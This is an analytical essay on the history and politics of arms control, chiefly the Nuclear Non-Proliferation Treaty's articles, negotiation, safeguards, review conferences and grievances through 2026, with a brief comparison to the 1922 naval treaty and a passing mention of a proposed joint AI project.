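Britain and the United States tried to preserve limits on the size of ships and guns after Japan left. *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (Hull, 1937) reports that in January 1937 Japan told the British it opposed a 14-inch limit on battleship guns unless there was also a limit on numbers. Japan had already been designing the *Yamato* class for three years. It finished only two of these battleships, which at 72,000 tons were about twice the size the Washington treaty had allowed. They broke no agreement, since Japan laid down the first in 1937, after its treaty obligations had ended. Building very large ships was one way to compensate for having fewer, especially as the Americans preferred battleships that could fit through the Panama Canal.

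Japan had little chance of matching the American navy in numbers. At the time of the Washington conference, its economy was 18 percent the size of America's. If that was still true, parity would have required Japan to spend about 5.6 times as large a share of its income on its navy as America did. Its shipbuilding capacity was also limited.

Japan had a head start, since in 1936 the United States was not planning to reach even its old treaty strength until 1942. In Papers Past's *The Withdrawal* (1936), the British naval writer Hector Bywater argued that Japan's exit made completing that program inevitable, and predicted that it would give America the world's greatest navy by 1942. By 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan, and its program was still growing.

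A Japanese government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942 and that Japan would eventually have to surrender "without a fight". The paper gave this as a reason to go to war soon, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

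## How was the split between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else justified?

Most states in the lower tier of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had no nuclear weapons to scrap, unlike Japan, which in 1922 gave up ships it had already built. These states gave up the right to make nuclear weapons, while five others kept their weapons. Supporters argued that this was safer than a world with many more nuclear states, that the treaty protected each country from its neighbors, that the lower tier would get civilian technology in return, and that the inequality would be temporary.

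### What each article requires

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The second ban applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state may still share bomb designs with another, as the United States had been doing with Britain since 1958.

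In Article II, the states in the lower tier promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Articles I and II also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", because an explosive for digging canals works much like a bomb. When India called its first test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, it relied on a distinction that these articles don't make.

Article III requires each lower-tier state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state must begin negotiating an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by the time it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States and the Grand Bargain* points out that they must police themselves and each other. Each can also veto sanctions and investigations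 in the UN Security Council.

Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promises cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, with no charge for research. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for these negotiations, although it sets one measured in months for the lower tier's inspection agreements.

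Article IX closes the upper tier to any state that had not exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Because that date had already passed, states had no reason to rush a test before signing. The rule also did not depend on which states deserved the weapon. Two days after China's first test, in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said China could not be considered simply another nuclear power, and contrasted it with the four "sober and serious states" that already had the bomb. The treaty still put China in the same category as those four, although neither China nor France joined until 1992. Charles Evans Hughes had used a similar rule in 1921, when he based each navy's share on the ships it already had.

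A test is easy to verify but a crude measure of who has the bomb. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a spectrum of positions between no weapons program and a secure arsenal. Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, according to Carl Robichaud's essay in the magazine Asterisk, but under Article IX it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

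Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block better terms for the lower tier, even if all the other members want them.

### The German question

In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed that the nuclear powers agree not to supply other countries with nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban. The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a later version, the Irish resolution, in December 1961, calling on all states to conclude a non-proliferation agreement. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), people who worried about proliferation at the time were thinking mainly of American weapons going to West Germany and other NATO allies, and much less of countries such as Iran or North Korea building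 their own.

West Germany held up the treaty for years. In 1960 the United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet that would give the Germans a share in nuclear defense without a bomb of their own. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, cites a 1962 American intelligence estimate that the Germans were anxious not to fall into a "second-class position" and would probably seek their own weapons eventually if they got no share in a common force. The Soviet Union fiercely opposed giving West Germany any share.

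In 1962 US Secretary of State Dean Rusk hinted that the United States might make concessions on NATO if the Soviet Union helped keep China from getting the bomb. Wheeler finds considerable evidence that President Kennedy let his envoy Averell Harriman make a similar offer in July 1963, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused to discuss China.

China's test removed that option and made the United States more worried about which country would get the bomb next. In January 1965, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former defense official, told Johnson to seek a treaty and compromise on the Multilateral Force. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted competing drafts that August and September. Johnson let the Multilateral Force lapse in 1966, and the two countries submitted separate but identical drafts in August 1967.

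West Germany got a place in NATO's new nuclear planning group. The alliance also kept its "dual-key" arrangements, under which allied forces train to use American warheads that stay in American custody in peacetime. Lawyers still dispute whether these arrangements are compatible with Articles I and II of the NPT. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, calls the question intractable.

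### What the other states won

The superpowers had drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but in 1965 the General Assembly had also asked for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India pressed hardest for this. It wanted limits on existing arsenals and, because it had fought a border war with China in 1962, protection against nuclear attack. Johnson had promised strong support to non-nuclear states that faced nuclear blackmail, but the treaty contains no such guarantee, and India never signed it.

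Mexico wrote the first draft of what became Article VI, on disarmament, and Sweden proposed stronger wording, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a study of the negotiating record. American and Soviet officials regarded general disarmament as virtually non-negotiable, so they accepted a duty to negotiate but not to reach an agreement. Chatham House, the London institute, judges that it might have been impossible to get enough signatures without Article VI. Non-nuclear states also won a review conference after five years, and the right for a majority to call another every five years after that.

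West Germany, Italy and Japan had growing nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would slow their plants down and expose commercial secrets, while their American and British competitors faced no inspections. Article III therefore says that safeguards must not hamper economic development. It also lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, which suited the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Japan then insisted on terms as favorable as Euratom's and did not ratify until 1976.

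Italy, at West Germany's urging, also obtained an initial 25-year term instead of a permanent commitment. A majority of parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear-weapon states had no veto over that vote, so the non-nuclear states had more power over the treaty's duration than over its content. William MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project also starts with interim terms, but the United States would hold a veto when they came up for renewal.

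When the General Assembly voted in June 1968, four states opposed the treaty and 21 abstained, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the IAEA's published list. A United Nations record shows that the sponsors had already softened their resolution so that it "commends" the treaty instead of endorsing it. South Africa voted in favor but stayed out of the treaty for more than 20 years, during which it built six nuclear bombs.

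### Fewer nuclear states

Siracusa's *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* quotes Kennedy telling reporters in 1963 that he was haunted by the prospect of 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Each new nuclear state adds an arsenal where accidents or thefts could happen, and it can draw other states into a war. The number of possible nuclear confrontations grows faster than the number of states. Five states form 10 pairs, nine form 36 and 20 form 190. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but a country that acquires the bomb usually has a particular enemy in mind.

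Some theorists doubt that proliferation is dangerous. Kenneth Waltz argued that "more may be better" because nuclear weapons make governments cautious. But as Julia Macdonald notes in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), this doesn't explain why the superpowers tried so hard to stop others from getting the bomb. They evidently thought that proliferation would hurt them. That doesn't show it would have made the rest of the world less safe, but the danger of accidents alone is a good reason to think it would have.

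The argument supports a freeze at any number of nuclear states, so it is not a reason to prefer five over three or none. It also doesn't address who benefits from a freeze. The United States wanted fewer nuclear states partly to keep its own freedom of action, which didn't benefit a country that might one day want to deter it.

### A promise from the neighbors

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that a country can feel safer without the bomb as more of its neighbors join the treaty. Two rivals that would each build nuclear weapons only if the other did need no other incentive to sign if each is confident that the other will keep its promise.

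This argument also helps explain why India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. They are the only UN members that have never joined, apart from South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. China was in the upper tier, so the treaty offered India no promise of restraint from the neighbor it feared most. Pakistan would not sign without India. Israel had hostile neighbors with much larger populations and doubted that a treaty would protect it.

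Neighbors could agree to mutual restraint without creating an upper tier. In 1967, Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region on equal terms, and all 33 countries there eventually signed. The NPT extended this mutual restraint to countries whose enemies were far away, but doing so required recognizing five states as exceptions.

### Safeguards before and after Iraq

States can trust a neighbor's promise more if somebody checks it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness* lists three things that help an arms control agreement work: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and the response to the violation. The IAEA handles detection, but the response depends on governments.

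Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find. Cameras and seals help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. But at a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent could hide the loss of 10 kilograms, which is more than the Nagasaki bomb's about 6 kilograms.

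A more serious weakness was that inspectors mostly went where the state had said its material was. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons program alongside its declared plants. Special UN teams destroyed the program. The IAEA also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and quicker access, including to places where the state has declared no nuclear material, so they can look for undeclared activity as well as check the accounts. Robichaud counts about 140 states that have accepted it. The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it, though refusing may attract suspicion. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed even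 with the protocol in place.

This made the treaty more unequal in one respect, because the lower tier accepted more inspection while the upper tier's weapons remained outside the system. It also made neighbors' promises to each other more believable, so a lower-tier state could reasonably resent being inspected and still be glad that its neighbor was inspected too.

### Payment in technology

Much civilian nuclear technology was available before the treaty, although it seems to be the clearest benefit that states received for giving up the bomb. President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes in the December 1953 speech that led to the IAEA, as Bunn recounts in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Many non-nuclear-weapon states already had American help with nuclear technology when they signed.

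The treaty also did not reserve access to civilian nuclear technology for its members. Article III lets parties sell nuclear material and equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state that accepts safeguards on the material involved, whether or not that state has joined the NPT. A non-member could therefore buy a reactor, accept inspections at that site and keep an uninspected program elsewhere. Members had a legal claim to cooperation that non-members lacked, but no particular supplier had to sell them a given plant.

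Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also brings the recipients closer to a weapon. Article IV sets no limit on enriching uranium or separating plutonium for fuel, and either process can also produce material for a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporters then drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that nuclear weapons spread more easily when suppliers compete for buyers and more slowly when a cartel controls sales. If so, withholding technology did more to prevent proliferation than sharing it, and some members were bound to be disappointed by the access they got under Article IV.

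### How temporary was the inequality?

The Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty's rules as tolerating the existing arsenals "at least temporarily". In the preamble, the parties declare their intention to end the arms race as soon as possible and look forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons. The 25-year term was consistent with seeing the split as temporary, since members could reconsider the bargain before it became permanent.

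The operative text is weaker. The preamble only states aims, while Article VI requires negotiation but names no first step, date or body to judge whether the talks are in good faith. Article VI also binds "each of the Parties", so a nuclear-weapon state can say it is waiting for the others. The 1922 treaty that gave Japan a lower naval ratio at least set a date when any party could give notice to end it.

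Arsenals did eventually shrink. Robichaud puts the American and Soviet stockpiles at the end of the Cold War at 57,000 weapons. Collin (2026), in *Is this the age of strategic nuclear piracy*, puts today's total for all nine nuclear-armed states at more than 12,000. The reduction has not moved any of the five out of the upper tier, because a state with a smaller arsenal is still a nuclear-weapon state. Under a status tier, a country can therefore disarm a great deal without making the treaty more equal. Members still extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

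### Superpower pressure and protection

Historians have found a good deal of evidence that the superpowers made sure other countries accepted the bargain, which the four arguments treat as voluntary. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States used treaties such as the NPT, along with alliances, sanctions and even preventive military action, to stop friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb.

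Alliances were probably the most useful of these tools. A state under American or Soviet protection had less need for its own bomb, and might lose that protection if it built one. Collin counts about 40 states, roughly a fifth of the treaty's lower tier, that have no nuclear weapons but whose defense policies rely on another state's. Most of the other states in that tier had no realistic prospect of building a bomb in 1968, so the guarantees covered a large share of the states whose decisions mattered most.

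*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the voluntary bargain and superpower pressure in one model. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will comply if they expect others to. A few want the bomb regardless and have to be coerced. Coercion is a heavy burden, and neither superpower wants to restrain its own allies while its rival's allies arm, so the two have to act together. They can sustain this only if few states need coercing. Enforcement therefore depends on most states complying voluntarily, which they can safely do because the superpowers restrain the rest.

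Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to their experience with France and China, allies that became much harder to manage once they had the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the forum with Macdonald, gives more weight to two other causes. Sharing weapons with allies became far more dangerous for Washington once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and Moscow worried mainly about Germany, not China. Khrushchev's refusal to discuss China in 1963 supports Nuti on Soviet motives, but American motives look closer to Coe and Vaynman's account, since Rusk and Kennedy kept raising China.

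Pressure also had limits. Pakistan mattered so much in the Cold War that Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said Washington still objected to its nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". The model also implies that the treaty is weaker when relations between the great powers worsen, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the system.

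### The forecasts of the 1960s

In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. A US intelligence estimate that June listed eight with the money and technical capacity to do so within a decade. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019) lists 11 countries that observers in the mid-1960s considered technically able to follow China in building nuclear weapons, at a time when many assumed that "those who could, would".

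| List | Later built weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | China, India, Israel, South Africa | Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany |
| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | China, India, Israel | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany |
| VCDNP, mid-1960s | India, Israel | Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, West Germany |

Today's nine nuclear-armed states are the original five plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. None of the three lists included Pakistan or North Korea. George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, believes that 30 to 40 countries would have nuclear weapons without it (*The World's Non-Proliferation Regime in Time*).

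The gap between the forecasts and the outcome is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the forecasts may have been wrong from the start. They mostly assessed which countries could build a bomb. According to the June 1963 estimate, only China, of the eight countries it covered, had started a weapons program.

The VCDNP list shows why it is hard to tell how much the treaty did to keep countries from building nuclear weapons. All nine countries that stayed without weapons accepted the treaty, and the two that built them did not. But seven of those nine also had American defense treaties in the 1960s, while India and Israel had none. Sweden and Switzerland are the strongest evidence that the treaty mattered, because they gave up the nuclear option without an ally's promise to defend them. But they may have decided that a bomb was not worth building, and then signed because signing meant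 giving up nothing they still wanted.

### What the statistics attribute to the treaty

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* points out that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea tested its first bomb after announcing that it had left. This record would be weak evidence that the treaty works, however, if only countries with no interest in the bomb had joined.

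A companion piece, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some governments never wanted a bomb and signed willingly. Others wanted one but signed under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stopped them. Still others inherited the treaty from earlier leaders and regretted it. The data don't distinguish these groups, and governments in the last two have every reason to pretend they belong to the first. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

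Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in 2016. They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They matched members with non-members that looked equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuit in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. They also found that membership reduced the chance of acquiring a weapon.

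Matching accounts only for what researchers can measure, so it can easily miss a government's secret wish for the bomb. If governments without that wish were more likely to join the treaty, the comparison exaggerates its effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few cases of proliferation to study, and historians disagree about when some programs began and ended.

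The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect, because it assumes that the NPT affects only its members. Article III restricts what members may export to non-members too. If those restrictions slowed weapons programs in non-member states, or if a non-member held back because its neighbor had joined, the difference between the two groups is smaller than the treaty's full effect.

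## What have the Non-Proliferation Treaty's grievances led to?

Nearly all the states in the NPT's lower tier have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Their main complaint is that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept the promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The five answer that they have made very large cuts to their arsenals since the Cold War and that the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament.

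Both sides can cite figures that support their case. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). That is a drop of more than 80 percent. But about 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts that figure roughly 130 above the year before. The overall total still fell slightly because the number of retired warheads dropped by 185, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

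### What Article VI requires

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges split seven to seven on the main point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using the weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not say whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

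All 14 judges agreed that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament, and they described Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result". The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, went further and said this duty had become customary law. If so, it also binds states that never joined the treaty, such as India, Israel and Pakistan.

*Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), by the American official Christopher Ford, rejects the court's reading. The opinion was only advisory, and nobody had asked the judges to interpret Article VI. The article says that members undertake to "pursue" negotiations. Its drafters wrote firm duties elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have added "and conclude" if they had meant it. Egypt and Burma wanted the article to require particular disarmament steps,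 but the superpowers refused. Gerard Smith, one of the American negotiators, said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

Ford adds that every member's duty under Article VI covers a treaty on general disarmament, which would include conventional forces. Most governments have done less about that than the United States and Russia have done about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan agrees that the five promised to negotiate rather than to disarm completely.

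The wording favors Ford, but his reading still requires genuine negotiations. At a debate hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, law professor Daniel Joyner argued that the five have failed even this test, because talks about limiting arsenals are not talks about getting rid of them. Ford also points out that the words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race and not to disarmament. That helps the five while their arsenals shrink but hurts them when the arsenals grow, because ending the arms race is the one thing the text requires them to do soon.

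### The 1995 extension

The lower tier's best chance to demand more came in 1995, when members had to decide how long to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. The non-aligned countries, mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances, wanted a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that they were divided over the extension, while the Western states all wanted a permanent one.

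The NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) adopted a package that made the treaty permanent and set out a disarmament program. Members would finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and immediately start talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

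The 1995 resolution on the Middle East was one of the concessions made to secure the treaty's permanent extension. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* concludes that members could not have agreed, without a vote, to extend the treaty permanently if they had ignored the Middle East. Arab states still describe the resolution as the reason they agreed, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East*.

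Rauf and Johnson, two specialists writing soon after the conference, call its decisions "interlinked but not conditional". The treaty became permanent immediately, whether or not the promises made at the conference were kept. If the members had chosen another 25-year term, they would have voted again in 2020 and could have asked what the five nuclear-weapon states had done in the meantime. But a fixed term would also have put every neighbor's promise not to build nuclear weapons at risk each time it ran out. Many lower-tier states probably cared more about those promises than about American or Russian disarmament, which would explain why they gave up their best leverage for so little.

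### Thirteen steps in 2000

The next review conference opened with other members criticizing the nuclear-weapon states for slow progress, and the United States in particular for failing to ratify the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*. The NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) reports that 28 of the 44 countries that must ratify the ban for it to take effect had done so by then, including Britain and France.

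Yet the conference ended with the strongest disarmament language members had ever agreed on. The Acronym Institute credits the New Agenda Coalition of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden. The Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* reprints the 13 steps that members agreed on. In the sixth, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Other steps called for irreversible cuts, lower readiness to launch, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in defense policy, and regular reports on progress. The steps set a five-year target for a treaty on fissile material but no date for eliminating weapons. Ford argues that they added no legal duties.

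| Promise | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 | 1995 | Done on time, but the ban is not in force |
| Negotiate a ban on fissile material for weapons | 1995 and 2000 | No treaty |
| Work toward a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995 | No such zone |
| Bring START II into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002 |
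| Eliminate the five states' arsenals | 2000 | About 9,235 warheads in their military stockpiles |

The nuclear-weapon states fully kept only one of their promises, to negotiate a test ban by 1996, and it was the only one with a firm date. This may be a coincidence, since the end of the Cold War had made a test ban fairly easy to negotiate by then. But a firm date lets other members say exactly when a state has broken its promise.

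### Three failed reviews

Review conferences work by consensus, so one state can block the final document. The last three have all failed, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains why. Nuclear-weapon states blocked the document in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

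The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the final document to eight pages but did not ask members to adopt it, because he could see they would not agree. One paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping that paragraph, but Iran refused to accept it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. The 1995 conference had warned that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities raised serious legal concerns. But many members also wanted to criticize Iran, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

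Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused each of the three deadlocks, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. This is sensible advice for 2022 and perhaps for 2026, but it is harder to apply to 2015, because Arab states thought they had received the Middle East zone in exchange for making the treaty permanent.

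The regional disputes also distracted from the argument about disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the latest failure on the five, who resisted serious discussion of disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened in successive drafts, including criticism of states that were modernizing and expanding their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons), and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. That principle addressed the lower tier's main worry about the 1995 decision.

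A failed review does not change members' legal duties, and the treaty remains in force. The American delegate nevertheless suggested that the review process might no longer be relevant. The next conference is due in 2031.

### The ban treaty

Some lower-tier states stopped waiting for the nuclear-weapon states and wrote a treaty without an upper tier. In 1996, the International Court of Justice had found that no universal prohibition of nuclear weapons existed. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) links that finding and Article VI to a 2016 General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and it came into force on 22 January 2021.

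The Carnegie Endowment says the failure of nuclear-armed states to show good faith on disarmament made support for a treaty banning nuclear weapons nearly inevitable. It doubts that the treaty will improve security or lead to disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states and many American allies boycotted the negotiations. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so in practice the ban binds countries that had already renounced them under the NPT.

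The ban treaty is an unusually mild revolt, because its members remain in the NPT and still accept inspections. They hope to make nuclear weapons less respectable, which could take decades, if it works at all.

### The end of New START

The five nuclear-weapon states' best defense against the complaint has been that their arsenals were shrinking, largely because of treaties between the United States and Russia. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*, 2026).

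Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. In September 2025 it offered to observe the limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

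Both countries could now put stored warheads back on their existing missiles. American land-based missiles, for example, carry 400 warheads and could carry up to 800. The Federation calculates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both governments loaded as many warheads as possible, although it considers this highly unlikely. France, also in the upper tier, announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

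China refuses to join disarmament talks for now, arguing that its forces are nowhere near the American or Russian level. SIPRI estimates China's military stockpile at 620 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A three-way freeze would hold China to about 17 percent of the American number, a far worse ratio than Japan received in 1922. The five nuclear-weapon states share a legal status under the treaty but have not agreed on a ratio between their arsenals.

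By October 2026 the major nuclear powers were holding only mid-level talks on reducing the nuclear danger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). The lack of high-level talks weakens the five's position more than the size of their arsenals does, because even on Ford's reading, Article VI requires them to try to negotiate. All five reaffirmed that duty in a January 2022 joint statement, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II*. The three largest powers can each point to a proposal. Russia offered to keep the old limits, the United States wants three-way negotiations, and China suggests an agreement never to use nuclear weapons first. But these proposals hardly overlap, and each asks more of the other two states than of the one making it.

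### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India objected to the tiers themselves. In May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. A few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in a Foreign Affairs article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the treaty's 1995 extension had made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever. He also asked why nuclear deterrence would not keep India safe if it kept Western countries safe.

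The comparison was with apartheid in South Africa, which fixed people's rights by birth, much as the treaty's 1967 cut-off permanently fixes a state's category. As a criticism of a status tier, this is hard to answer because the cut-off date has no moral basis. The comparison is weaker on consent, because Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid, while nearly every lower-tier state chose to join the NPT and India was free to stay out.

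Because India stayed out of the treaty, it lost access to most nuclear trade after its 1974 test. From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers outside the upper tier to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants. The 1995 package repeated that rule and added that buyers should make a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a deal to exempt India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and the plants that supplied them. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members all belonged to the NPT, waived its rule for India.

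Supporters made a reasonable case for the exemption. India was not going to disarm, and the deal brought more of its reactors under inspection. India had also been careful about nuclear exports, and Washington wanted a partner to balance China. Critics answered that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. SIPRI now puts India's arsenal at 190 warheads, 10 more than a year earlier.

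The greater damage was to the treaty's central bargain. Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programs and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. India received much the same access to civilian technology without giving up any weapons. It is still not legally a nuclear-weapon state, but the exemption removed the main penalty for staying outside the treaty. It also showed that an outsider's treatment may depend on how much the great powers want its friendship. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one.

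Pakistan tested nuclear weapons about two weeks after India did in 1998, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 170 warheads. It damaged the treaty most through exports. A. Q. Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but SIPRI estimates that it has about 90. The 1995 Middle East resolution expressed concern about uninspected nuclear facilities in the region and called on every state there to join the NPT, without naming Israel. For Egypt and other Arab members, an uninspected arsenal in a neighboring state is a more immediate grievance than the American or Russian arsenals.

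### Protest, hedging and violation

Most dissatisfied members protest but keep complying. Some hedge within the rules by developing technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, or by refusing inspections that the treaty doesn't require. A few have violated the treaty by working secretly toward a weapon.

Protest is by far the most common result. The New Agenda Coalition harshly criticized the five nuclear-weapon states in 2000, and all seven of its members are still in the treaty. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 because promised talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place, but it didn't leave the NPT. Complaints alone are a poor guide to what a government intends. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* notes that some of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament in the original negotiations also had nuclear ambitions.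 Ireland and India both campaigned for restraint in those years, but only India went on to build a bomb.

Hedging is harder to link to these grievances. Japan separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and Brazil enriches uranium, both legally and under safeguards. Energy policy and dangerous neighbors can explain Japan's choice, and resentment of Article VI seems to have little to do with it. Resentment better explains Brazil's position. In its 2008 defense strategy, Brazil ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and it has not accepted the tougher inspections of the Additional Protocol. Egypt has also refused the protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty. In Brazil and Egypt, the grievance has left inspectors with fewer powers than the protocol would give them.

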